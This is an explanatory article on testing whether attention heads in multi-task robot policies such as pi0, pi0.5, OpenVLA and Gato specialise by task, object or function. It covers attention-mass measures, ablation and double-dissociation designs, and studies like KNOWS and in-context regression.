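# Do attention heads specialise in multi-task robot policies? How to test it and what the evidence shows

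## What an attention head is in a policy that does many tasks

A robot policy is a model that maps what a robot senses to its next actions. A multi-task policy covers many skills with one set of weights, and a written instruction such as "put the scissors in the drawer" tells it which one to perform. The best-known family is the vision-language-action model (VLA). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a model that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and is built on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a single VLA trained on 68 tasks across seven robot configurations, plus a public collection of data from 22 robots.

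These policies are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from one position in the input to another. Testing whether individual heads in a robot policy specialise in particular tasks, kinds of input or objects requires first defining what a single head is, which differs from policy to policy.

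### From camera images to motor commands

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. Roboticists use the word "token" loosely. Black and colleagues, for example, apply it to any slot in the sequence, whether it holds a word from a fixed vocabulary or a list of continuous numbers. The model represents every token as a vector.

A vision encoder cuts each camera image into square patches and produces one vector per patch. A projection layer then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. In the configuration of OpenTau, a code library that reimplements the π models, one image becomes 256 tokens, so a robot with three cameras contributes 768. The instruction adds perhaps a dozen. In π0, a linear layer turns the robot's body state (its joint angles) into a single token. Image tokens therefore outnumber all others even before training, and a head that spread its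 attention evenly across all tokens would place more than nine tenths of it on images.

The policy outputs a command for the arm. Policies differ a good deal in how they produce this command, and those differences determine which attention heads they have.

### What one head computes

Take the vectors of all tokens as they enter a layer. A head multiplies each of them by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, who pick out heads in π0 and its successor for retraining, write the head's output in the standard form

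$$\text{head}(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d$ is the length of one query. For a single token $i$ the formula unpacks into two steps:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The first step compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights that add up to one. A mask can set some of the weights to zero in advance, so that token $i$ receives no information from those tokens. The second step averages the values using those weights, which gives $z_i$. A fourth matrix, the output projection, then maps $z_i$ back to full length, and the layer adds the result and the contributions of its other heads to the vector of token $i$.

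A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values and output projection separately determine what it writes after reading there. An attention map, a heat map of the weights $a_{ij}$ over a camera image, shows only where the head reads.

How far the two can come apart is easy to calculate. Suppose a head gives token $t$ the weight $a$, and an experimenter deletes that token and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. Call the new output $\bar{v}$. Then the deletion has changed the output by exactly

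$$z_i - \bar{v} = a\,(v_t - \bar{v})$$

Deleting a token with a heavy attention weight barely changes the head's output $z_i$ if the token's value is close to the average of the others, while deleting one with a modest weight can change it a lot if the value is unusual. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, raise the same problem for their own head scores, which are based on such deletions, and compare each deletion with deletions of control tokens. Even a large change in $z_i$ may have little effect if the output projection shrinks it.

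### Three layouts

The simplest layout puts image patches, words and actions in a single stream of tokens. *OpenVLA* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a vision-language model built on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. It divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, and these bins replace the 256 least used tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model then outputs an arm movement as seven tokens, one after another, just as it would output words. For each movement it receives one image and one instruction, without earlier frames or joint angles (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Each attention head in the language model uses one set of weights for all three kinds of token, so if a head handles only images,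 it came to do so in training.

π0 has a second set of weights. Its backbone is PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model with three billion parameters, and beside it stands an action expert of 300 million parameters that starts from scratch. Images and words pass through the backbone, joint angles and actions through the expert, and the two meet only in the attention layers. The expert produces 50 consecutive actions together. It begins with random noise and moves all 50 towards a plausible movement in ten small steps, a method called flow matching. The mask divides the tokens into three blocks. Images and instruction read one another and nothing else, the joint-angle token reads them and itself, and the action tokens read everything.

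Because of that mask, heads in π0's backbone never receive joint angles and so cannot respond to them. The successor model, described in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), includes the joint angles in the prompt as text tokens, which backbone heads can attend to. It keeps the rule that backbone tokens cannot attend to the action expert. Findings about body-state heads in one model are therefore weak evidence about the other, even though the models are closely related.

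NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 also joins a backbone to an action module, but through separate cross-attention layers, in which action tokens attend to the backbone's output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes an action module of 32 layers that alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. By default, the words of the instruction are available to cross-attention only in every fourth layer. Heads in the other layers do not attend to the instruction directly because the designers masked it, so this difference between heads is not learned.

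The third layout is that of the world-action model (WAM), which generates future video together with actions. In the WAMs that Zhu and colleagues study, video tokens and action tokens have separate heads. Each action head attends to the keys and values of the video head at the same layer and index. A video head therefore contributes to the predicted video and also supplies information to its paired action head. The study's search covers 720 video heads in a pretrained WAM. In Zero-WAM, one of the two models the researchers adapt, a video of a person doing a new task can replace the written instruction.

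### The 144 heads of π0's backbone

Mitra and colleagues describe π0's backbone as 18 layers of 8 heads each, or 144 heads in total. The appendices of both π papers give 18 heads per layer instead, which looks like the layer count copied into the wrong field. PaliGemma contains the smaller of two language models that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind presented in *Gemma* (2024). The team lists 8 heads of size 256 for that model, which matches its width of 2,048. The total of 144 leaves out the action expert, which also has 18 layers of 8 heads, and the vision encoder, which has 27 layers of 16 heads in OpenTau's configuration.

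The 144 heads are also not fully separate, because the model uses multi-query attention, in which all eight heads of a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. Google's *Gemma explained* describes the heads as focusing on the same underlying representation through different query projections. Each head has its own query matrix and slice of the output projection. Based on the published dimensions, each head has about a million weights of its own, and all eight share another million.

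Two heads in the same layer with the same attention pattern would therefore gather the same vector, and would differ only in how their slices of the output projection transform it. Retraining the keys or values used by one head also changes the other seven. Mitra and colleagues avoid this by adapting only the query matrices of the heads they select, although they also adapt the feed-forward part of the same layers, which is not specific to any head. Zeroing a head's output is cleaner, since it leaves the shared keys and values in place for the rest of the layer. Still, evidence that the fifth head of layer nine matters may partly reflect the importance of layer nine as a whole.

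The action expert receives information from the backbone only through these shared keys and values. A backbone head can therefore affect π0's actions only by changing token vectors from which a later layer computes its keys and values. The eight heads in the last layer cannot affect the actions, because no layer comes after them. If removing them changes the robot's behaviour, that suggests a bug in the experiment.

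In newer models, fewer heads share each set of keys and values. The backbone in OpenTau's version of π0.6, a later model in the series, has 34 layers, each with eight heads and four sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set.

### Closed-loop success, benchmarks and LoRA

There are two ways to evaluate an altered policy. One is to feed it recorded observations and measure how far its predicted actions differ from the demonstrator's. The other is to let it control the robot, so that each action changes what the cameras show next, and measure the share of full episodes it completes, called its closed-loop success rate. On its faster robots, π0 takes in new images every half second, after executing 25 of its 50 predicted actions, so it has many chances to correct or compound an error. A small error on recorded data can therefore lead the robot to drop a cup, or only to take a slightly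 crooked path to it.

Success rates are also noisy. Mitra and colleagues run 40 trials per task on a real arm, so a score of 50 percent has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Some reported percentages also measure partial progress rather than completed episodes. For π0.5, Black and colleagues report the percentage of rubric points earned, with one point for picking up a dish and another for getting it into the sink.

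LIBERO, RoboTwin and DROID recur in the experiments. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of table-top manipulation. Wulff and Cangelosi use its LIBERO-10 subset, which has ten long tasks filmed by a table camera and a wrist camera. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Zhu and colleagues adapt their models with 43 of its tasks and test them on six others. DROID is a large and varied collection of demonstrations on real robots. The name also refers to the collection's standard hardware, a seven-joint Franka arm with a gripper and three cameras. Physical Intelligence, which develops the π models, has released checkpoints (saved weights) for LIBERO and DROID.

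A released checkpoint seldom works well in a new room. When Mitra and colleagues tried the DROID version of π0 on their own arm without further training, it put a marker into a mug in 15 percent of trials and failed every trial that called for pressing a button hard. Users therefore fine-tune, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

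$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than the dimensions of $W$. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. *OpenVLA* (Kim et al.) showed that LoRA can adapt a seven-billion-parameter policy on consumer graphics cards. LoRA restricts the correction to a low-rank matrix but doesn't specify which weights to correct. It is usually applied to the heads without regard to what they do.

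### What depends on the answer

If attention heads specialise by task, the choice of which ones to fine-tune could matter a great deal. Each fine-tuning run on a multi-task policy risks damaging its existing skills, and retraining only the heads that serve the new task could limit that risk. If every task uses the same heads, selecting among them would not protect those skills.

Specialised heads could also help engineers diagnose failures. Zhu and colleagues distinguish failures where the predicted video misses the right object from failures where the video is plausible but the arm does not follow it. Both may look like a missed grasp to an observer. If engineers could trace each kind of failure to its own group of heads, they would know whether to collect more data on objects or on movement.

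Wulff and Cangelosi ask whether the actions of current VLAs depend on the instruction or largely on visual cues and superficial correlations. Success rates often don't distinguish the two. If training scenes always had a red cup in the same spot, a robot that picks it up out of habit scores the same as one that follows the instruction, as long as the cup stays there during testing. Zhong and colleagues note that VLA research has mostly pursued capability and call for more work on safety. A monitor that tracks a few instruction-reading heads during operation would be easy to build, provided such heads exist and stay the same after fine-tuning. But if the instruction also reaches the actions by other routes, the monitor could show nothing wrong while the robot acts on something else.

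## What would count as specialisation

Someone who calls a head in a robot policy "the drawer head" may mean that it attends to the drawer, that its output differs when the robot is working on a drawer, or that the robot fails at drawer tasks without it. Each claim requires a different experiment. People often confuse the three because they care about the last but the first is easiest to check.

### Attention, information and need

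The attention claim is that the head puts most of its weight $a_{ij}$ on certain tokens, or on different tokens in different tasks. The information claim is that the robot's current task can be worked out from the head's output $z_i$. The need claim is that removing the head from the policy reduces success on one task more than on the others.

A hypothetical policy closes drawers and puts markers into mugs at the same table. One of its heads attends almost entirely to the gripper's fingers. This attention is very selective, but it is the same in both tasks, and the head's output looks the same whether the robot is reaching for a drawer or a marker. Another head may attend to the left edge of the table in drawer episodes and the right edge in marker episodes, yet produce much the same output in both because the patches at the two edges have similar value vectors.

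Information about the task is easy to find in a robot policy, so finding it in a head's output doesn't show that the robot needs that head. Suppose a head attends to the instruction, and a simple classifier trained on its output separates two tasks every time. If a dozen other heads attend to the same words, the robot might perform both tasks just as well with this head removed. Similarly, if drawers appear only in drawer episodes, nearly every head that attends to the images will have an output that differs between the tasks, including heads with no influence on the arm.

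A head can also be essential without being specialised. If removing a head makes the robot fail at every task, the robot needs that head for drawer tasks, but no more than for any other task.

Trained models also show that a head's attention pattern does not always reveal whether a task needs that head. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers with six layers of six heads on groups of related tasks. One task in each group had only short examples, and the researchers studied when the model could handle longer inputs on that task because it had seen them in another. During training they tracked two measures of how similarly the model handled the tasks. The first compared attention matrices, and the second compared how much accuracy fell on each task when they replaced a head's output with its average over the batch. In arithmetic tasks, both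 measures correlated with the transfer between tasks. In string tasks such as copying text, only the second did, so attention maps alone would have been a poor guide to which heads the tasks shared. The evidence is correlational and concerns whole sets of heads rather than single ones.

Whether a model needs a head can also depend on how the model is run during the test. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, studied a two-layer transformer that copies and sorts sequences of coloured shapes. Removing one of its five heads barely affected any task when the researchers gave the model the correct preceding items, but made the model considerably more accurate when it had to continue from its own outputs. Robot policies face the same difference between recorded observations and closed-loop control, so a head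 that seems to have little effect on recordings may help or hurt performance once the robot acts.

### Specialised to what?

Even sound evidence that a policy needs a head does not show what the head does. The head might serve one named task, one modality (a kind of input, such as language), one category of object, or a function that many tasks share, such as finding the next object to grasp. Removing the head would lead to different failures in each case. The table shows what should happen when an experimenter removes a group of heads of each kind, in a scene with a mug, a marker, a shelf, a drawer and a button, where the robot needs the instruction to know what to do.

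| Heads specialised to | Mug onto shelf | Mug into drawer | Marker into drawer | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task "mug onto shelf" | fails | works | works | works |
| Mugs | fails | fails | works | works |
| Finding what to grasp next | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Language | fails | fails | fails | fails |

An experiment that compares only the shelf task with the button task gives the same result for the first three rows, so it can't show whether the heads serve the "mug onto shelf" task, mugs or grasping in general. Because most robot tasks combine objects, places and movements, an effect that appears in only one of two very different tasks is weak evidence that the heads specialise in the task itself.

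The scene matters as much as the choice of tasks, because a test for language heads requires scenes that allow more than one task. If the table held only a button, a policy might press it without any instruction, and the language heads would then appear to serve only the other tasks.

Li and McClelland found a clear example of a function shared across tasks. Their model learned six tasks: copying a sequence, reversing it, grouping its items by shape or by colour, and sorting them with shape or colour as the first criterion. One head in the second layer attended to the first item of the next group in all four grouping and sorting tasks, and removing it reduced accuracy on them. Most of the heads contributed to several tasks. Similarly, an attention head in a robot policy that located the next object to grasp would attend to a mug in one task and a marker in another. Someone who looked only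 at the first task could mistake it for a head that detects mugs.

### Single and double dissociation

The need claim is comparative, so testing it takes at least two tasks. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when inferring the functions of brain regions from patients with injuries, and neural network researchers have borrowed their terms. In a single dissociation, removing one group of heads (A) harms task 1 much more than task 2. In a double dissociation, removing a second group (B) also harms task 2 more than task 1.

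The following success rates, in percent, are invented. In both cases the intact policy completes 90 percent of episodes on each task.

| | Marker into mug | Close drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: group A removed | 40 | 80 |
| Case 1: group B removed | 80 | 35 |
| Case 2: group A removed | 40 | 85 |
| Case 2: group B removed | 40 | 85 |

Removing only group A gives much the same result in both cases. The marker task loses 50 points and the drawer task loses five or ten. In case 2, removing group B has exactly the same effect, so the result doesn't show that group A handles markers. The marker task is more fragile because dropping a marker into a mug takes more precision than pushing a drawer shut, so damage of any kind affects it first.

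Case 1 passes. A difference in how fragile the tasks are cannot explain the result, since removing group B harms the drawer task more than the other task. Group A cannot simply be the more important group either, because then removing it would do more damage to both tasks than removing group B. But case 1 doesn't show that the groups are separate modules, because removing either group still lowers the score on the less affected task by ten points.

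### A test on seven language models

*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early systematic test of this kind, using only text and no robots. It covered seven pretrained language models (GPT, GPT-2, TinyBERT, two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3), each with between 67 and 355 million parameters and between 72 and 384 heads. The researchers fine-tuned each model on pairs of tasks drawn from five: classifying news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, matching questions to answers, and classifying sentiment.

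They then ranked the heads for each task by how strongly the task's loss responded to a small change in the strength of a head's output, and zeroed the top 30 percent. Write $H_A$ for the top heads of task A, and $RP_A(H)$ for accuracy on task A after removing the heads $H$, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The dissociation scores are

$$D_A = RP_A(H_B) - RP_A(H_A), \qquad D_B = RP_B(H_A) - RP_B(H_B)$$

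and the overall score $D$ is their average. $D_A$ is positive when task A suffers more from losing its own top heads than from losing those of task B. With more than two tasks, the first term becomes an average over the other tasks' heads. In the invented example, case 1 gives scores of 44 and 50 percent, and case 2 gives zero for both.

Li and colleagues count two positive scores as a double dissociation and call the specialisation distinct when $D$ reaches 10 percent. Every model showed a double dissociation on every pair of tasks. The smaller BERT reached 10 percent on four of the ten pairs, while RoBERTa averaged 13.4 percent across all ten. As a control, the researchers froze the smaller BERT and trained only its output layers. This lowered the average score by about six points and made some scores negative, which suggests most of the specialisation arose when the model learned the tasks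 together, rather than in pretraining.

A positive score means less than it may seem to. When the researchers trained the smaller BERT on all five tasks at once, they measured these accuracies, in percent, for sentence inference and sentiment:

| Heads removed | Inference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.91 | 92.05 |
| Random 30 percent | 80.68 | 91.23 |
| Top 30 percent for inference | 58.23 | 85.32 |
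| Top 30 percent for sentiment | 69.50 | 82.45 |

Each task loses the most accuracy when its own heads are removed, so both scores are positive, at about 13 and 3 percent. But removing the sentiment heads cuts inference accuracy by 17 percent of its original value and sentiment accuracy by only 10 percent. This pair therefore fails the stricter definition, which requires that removing each group of heads harm its own task the most.

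The two comparisons always give the same average $D$ and differ only in how they divide it. Comparing within a task, as the formula does, cancels out differences in how fragile the tasks are, while comparing within a group of heads cancels out differences in how important the groups are overall. Both kinds of crossing are evidence that the groups differ in function, but only the second kind justifies calling a group "the heads for sentiment".

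The groups also overlap heavily. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, the same number as π0's backbone, so each task's top 30 percent contains 43. Any two tasks share about 25 to 36 of those 43 heads (58 to 84 percent). This overlap fits a large shared core plus a smaller set of heads that matter more to one task than to another. It fits less well with Li and colleagues' description of a double dissociation as a sign that each task needs a unique group of heads.

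#### Task similarity

The more similar two tasks were, the lower their dissociation score. This held for four measures of similarity, including one that used brain scans of people reading. However, all four depend on the language model that supplies the representations.

A simpler explanation is that the heads might have specialised to the input format. Three of the tasks take two sentences as input and two take one. In the smaller BERT, pairs of tasks with different formats had an average score of 12.7 percent, against 3.0 percent for pairs with the same format. The researchers rewrote the news task so that the model received two articles and had to decide whether they shared a topic. The task's score went from 10.1 to 10.6 percent against question matching, which takes two sentences, and from 3.5 to 4.1 percent against sentiment, which takes one. Changing the format made almost no difference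 to the scores, so the format was probably not the cause.

Robot studies could use the same design to separate the possibilities in the earlier table, for example by keeping the movement fixed and changing the object. Near-identical tasks, such as picking up a red cup and picking up a blue one, are likely to give weak results, so a failure to find specialisation between them provides little evidence about the policy as a whole.

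The 10 percent threshold transfers less well because language benchmarks have thousands of test items, while robot experiments often have a few dozen trials. If a policy normally succeeds 90 percent of the time and around 50 percent of the time after a group is removed, 40 trials for each combination of task and removed group give $D$ a standard error of about nine percentage points. A true score of 10 percent would then be hard to distinguish from zero. Around 500 episodes per combination would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, which is practical in simulation but very slow on a real arm.

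#### Training only the important heads

Li and colleagues also based a training method on their measurements. The model learns all tasks together for most of the run. In the last part, typically a tenth, each task updates only its own most important heads, while the parameters outside the attention heads train as before. Dissociation scores rose, and average performance across five models rose by 0.76 points on GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks.

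The largest gain was on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with a small dataset where joint training had lowered the score. The larger BERT scored 60.5 when trained on that task alone, 56.8 when trained on all the tasks together, and 60.0 with the new method.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right heads. In a control, each task updated an equally large random set of heads. On GLUE's development data, random heads raised the smaller BERT's average from 82.64 to 82.71 and important heads raised it to 83.41, so the choice of heads accounted for nearly all of a small gain. When the same models then learned to classify film reviews from four examples, accuracy rose from 72.2 percent to 77.8 with random heads and 80.5 with important ones. About two thirds of that gain did not depend on knowing what the heads do. Dividing the heads among tasks may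 help simply because the tasks then interfere less with one another.

### How many heads, how many tasks

In the language models, tasks shared most of their important heads, possibly because there were too few for each task to have its own. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model small enough to show how this works. The paper proves several results about a single task. Its account of several tasks rests on experiments with two tasks and one to four heads, and the researchers extend those findings to $N$ tasks by argument.

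The model is one layer of attention with no feed-forward part. It receives 40 worked examples, each with six input numbers and two responses, and must predict both responses for a new set of inputs. Each response counts as a task. The first response is a weighted sum of inputs one to four, plus noise, and the second is a weighted sum of inputs three to six. The weights change with every sequence, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

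To see why a task needs two heads, start with one response $y$. A head compares the new inputs with those of each example $\ell$, which gives a similarity $s_\ell$, and averages the examples' responses with softmax weights. Those weights are all positive and add up to one. A single head can therefore output only a scaled average of the responses, while the right answer is a linear function of the inputs. Training solves this with a pair of heads of opposite sign:

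$$\hat{y} = \mu\left(\frac{\sum_\ell y_\ell\, e^{\omega s_\ell}}{\sum_\ell e^{\omega s_\ell}} - \frac{\sum_\ell y_\ell\, e^{-\omega s_\ell}}{\sum_\ell e^{-\omega s_\ell}}\right) \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell (s_\ell - \bar{s})\, y_\ell$$

Here $L$ is the number of examples, $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity, and $\omega$ and $\mu$ are learned. The approximation holds because $\omega$ is small, which makes $e^{\omega s}$ close to $1 + \omega s$. The constant 1 contributes the plain average of the responses, which the subtraction removes. The remainder is linear in the new inputs and, apart from the correction for $\bar{s}$, matches the prediction from one step of gradient descent on the examples.

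With two tasks and four heads, the model learned one such pair per task. Each pair ignored the inputs its task does not use and contributed only to that task's response. He et al. expect that with at least $2N$ heads for $N$ tasks, the heads will likewise form $N$ groups of two or more.

With three heads, the model could not give each task its own pair, and all three heads served both tasks. One acted as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second. The model still learned essentially the same predictor as with four heads. Every useful signal is a difference between heads, because only differences cancel the plain average, and three heads provide the two independent differences that two tasks need. The researchers call this superposition and expect it whenever the number of heads lies between 2 and $2N$. The arrangement varied when they repeated the training.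 With exactly two heads, both tasks used the same pair and the same similarity weights, so the model no longer tailored its predictor to each task.

Even these thresholds depend on the setting. He and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which there were as many heads as tasks and each head learned a different task. That analysis assumed specially chosen starting weights and tasks that use separate inputs. With two heads and two tasks, training can therefore end with each head handling one task or with both heads fully sharing both tasks.

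None of these numbers applies to a large policy. The small model needs pairs because its single attention layer has to compute a linear function, whereas π0 has many layers with feed-forward parts between them and can cancel an unwanted average in other ways. The word "task" also has a different meaning in robotics. The small model predicts both responses at once from the same inputs, and each response has its own place in the output, so a head can serve one task by writing only there. A robot does one task at a time, and closing a drawer uses the same joint commands as lifting a mug. A head that served only drawers would have to become active when the instruction or the scene required it, which the regression model never has to learn.

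In the three-head case, removing any one head would damage both tasks. A dissociation test could therefore find no specialisation, even though the model computes a separate predictor for each task. Tests that remove one head at a time can miss this separation because it exists in combinations of heads.

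## Measuring what each head attends to

A policy computes every head's attention weights each time it plans a movement, so an experimenter can test the attention claim just by recording the weights and adding them up. The meaning of the total depends on which tokens the experimenter counts, and studies of robot policies count different ones.

### Attention mass and the uniform baseline

The experimenter first picks the query tokens, which are the tokens whose attention is measured. Action tokens show what the policy attends to while computing a movement, and a state token can serve the same purpose. Instruction tokens show how the model connects words with parts of the image.

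Next come the tokens that these queries can attend to. The experimenter sorts them into groups, such as images, instruction and body state, and sums the weights in each group. π0.5 receives the joint angles as text, so there the experimenter has to separate them from the instruction. Averaging over query tokens, timesteps and episodes gives the attention mass of head $h$ on group $G$:

$$m_h(G) = \frac{1}{|T|\,|Q|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in G} a^{(h)}_{ij}(t)$$

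Here $Q$ is the set of query tokens and $T$ the set of recorded timesteps. The last step compares this mass with that of a head that attends uniformly to all $N$ available tokens:

$$r_h(G) = \frac{m_h(G)}{|G|/N}$$

Take a robot with two cameras (512 image tokens), an instruction of 20 tokens and one state token, and an invented head:

| Group | Tokens | Uniform head | Invented head | Ratio $r_h$ |
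|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 512 | 96.1% | 60% | 0.62 |
| Instruction | 20 | 3.8% | 35% | 9.3 |
| Body state | 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 27 |

This head attends to images less than chance would predict and to the instruction about nine times as much, although its raw attention mass makes it look like a vision head. The ratio to chance can also mislead, since a single token reaches a ratio of 27 with only 5 percent of the mass, so a study should report both raw mass and the ratio.

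$N$ must include every token that the mask lets the queries attend to. In π0 the action tokens also attend to one another, so $N$ must include all 50 of them, which lowers the uniform share of images in the example to 88 percent.

Averaging attention over a whole episode hides changes over time. In a task of turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it, *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that attention moved from the stove to the pot. An average over the episode would show partial attention to both.

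The groups also sort tokens by position, but information moves between positions. In π0.5, image tokens attend to the instruction before action tokens attend to the image tokens. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of the requested object in the instruction. The keys of the image tokens that showed the named objects then changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those elsewhere in the image. An action-expert head with all its attention on image tokens can therefore still pick up information from the instruction. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), a study of how many planned actions a robot should execute before replanning, infers that direct attention to language is largely superfluous by the time the model generates actions.

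### Gato's hand-picked heads

Attention maps of multi-task policies go back at least to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), in which Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind presented Gato. They trained this single network on 604 control tasks, plus text and images, and it could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Their maps for Breakout, block stacking and several other tasks show some heads tracking the relevant objects.

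To draw a map, Reed and colleagues recomputed the softmax over the attention scores among the tokens of a single timestep. They then averaged the weight that each image patch received from all later tokens in that timestep, which included other image patches as well as actions. Because the recomputed softmax leaves out earlier timesteps, the map doesn't show how much attention a head gave to them.

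The bigger limitation is that the researchers picked the heads for their maps by hand. Gato has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers, and they chose from the first layer, where they found the maps easiest to interpret. The maps show that some heads track objects, but not how common those heads are, since a few striking maps could come from a model with five such heads or one with 300.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool that displays every attention head in a language model as a thumbnail. For the larger version of BERT, this means 384 patterns per input. Scoring every head by the same rule then makes the heads comparable.

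### One head that finds the target

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a scoring for π0.5. The paper introduces KNOWS, a collision-avoidance filter that treats every object as an obstacle except the robot's target. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify obstacles, which was too slow to repeat during an episode. KNOWS instead identifies the target from a single attention head of the policy.

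To find that head, Park and colleagues ran π0.5 for four episodes, one for each task in one suite of SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. A filter with access to the simulator's true object positions prevented collisions during these runs. They scored each head by its average attention mass on the current target, which was the object to pick up while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing. Only a few heads scored high. Layer 12 had the highest average, followed by layer 8, and the wrist camera showed the same pattern more weakly. Head 3 of layer 12 scored highest, and the researchers used it in all four task suites. Its queries come from action tokens and its keys from image tokens, so it is a head of the action expert.

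During an episode KNOWS tracks every object and computes a density for each:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_{t} m_{i,t}}{\sum_{t} \alpha_{i,t}}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the head's attention mass on object $i$ at step $t$, $\alpha_{i,t}$ is the object's visible area in the image, and the sums run over the most recent frames. Dividing by area, like comparing with the uniform baseline, corrects for the extra attention a large object gets just by covering more patches. The filter treats the object with the highest density as the target if its density is far enough above the second highest. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. It then changes the commanded movement as little as possible to keep the gripper clear of the obstacles.

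Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with the unfiltered policy and with a simpler filter, which gets the true position of one obstacle at the start and never updates it. These percentages of episodes are averages over the four suites, calculated from their results. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

| | Static obstacles: collisions | Static obstacles: safe success | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe success |
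|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82 | 16 | 76 | 21 |
| Fixed obstacle position | 21 | 59 | 71 | 26 |
| KNOWS | 27 | 57 | 27 | 56 |

The paper's headline gain of 43 percent is a drop of 43 percentage points in collisions with moving obstacles. Much of it probably comes from the object tracker, because the simpler filter keeps avoiding the place the obstacle has left. The static scenes are better evidence about the head. In those scenes, KNOWS nearly matches a filter that is given the object to avoid from the start, although it does much worse in one setting with long tasks (39.5 percent collisions against 14). Running the same tracker with a randomly chosen head would show how much this head contributes.

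The head's attention also predicted whether the robot would succeed. Park and colleagues recorded it in 80 long-task episodes, 44 of them successful, without using the recordings to control the robot. Attention density on the target early in the episode predicted success with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for density on the destination over the same period. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. The prediction therefore depends on where the head attends, not just on how concentrated its attention is. Easy scenes could still explain the result, since a target that is easy to see may also be easy to grasp. None of the experiments test whether the robot needs this head, because they all leave the policy unmodified.

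KNOWS also computes the softmax over the image tokens of only one camera, which is fast (0.8 milliseconds per reading) but discards how much of its total attention a head gives to images. For example, a head that gives 2 percent of its attention to the camera image, and four fifths of that to a mug, scores 80 percent on this measure. A head that gives the image 60 percent, and half of that to the mug, scores 50 percent, though it puts about 19 times as much of its attention on the mug. If the researchers scored the heads in the same way, the highest-scoring head could be one that mostly attends to something other than the image.

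### A target head or a mug head?

Every task in LIBERO's Spatial suite, which SafeLIBERO adapts, is to put a black bowl on a plate. The four scoring episodes came from that suite, so they could hardly show whether a head follows the target or detects bowls or plates. The head was also useful in the other suites, where the robot handles other objects, which suggests that it follows the target.

A target head belongs with the "finding what to grasp next" heads in the earlier table, not the mug heads, even though its attention maps differ completely between mug tasks and marker tasks.

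To distinguish a head that tracks the mug from one that tracks the instructed target, an experimenter can put a mug and a marker on the table and change only the instruction. When the target changes from the mug to the marker, the target head shifts its attention to the marker, while the mug head stays on the mug. A third kind of head attends to whichever object the robot usually handled in that scene during training. If that was the mug, this head also stays on the mug, so the experimenter also needs to test a scene in which the marker was the usual target, or move the objects.

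Several groups have run versions of this test, though mostly on attention averaged over heads. *APT* (2026) keeps the scene fixed, varies the target among four objects, and shows selected examples in which attention gathers around the current target. In an example from *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the target in the instruction changes from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the target words stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasps it both times.

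Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 in five LIBERO scenes, leaving each scene unchanged but asking for a different object. They measured attention from the words naming that object, averaged over all 144 backbone heads. The requested object received 4.50 times the attention of an average image patch. The object standing where the requested one had stood in training received 2.30 times the average, and the place of the scene's original task received 1.00 times. Yet the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes. In 157, it went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The attention maps alone would have suggested that π0.5 follows instructions well.

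In a related test, they checked whether an object attracts attention because of its name or its appearance. Across nine objects moved to new places, an object received 6.38 times the image's average attention when the instruction named it, and 1.30 times when the instruction named something else. A general preference for conspicuous objects can't explain this difference. Running the same comparison on each head separately would identify target heads, which an average over 144 heads can't do.

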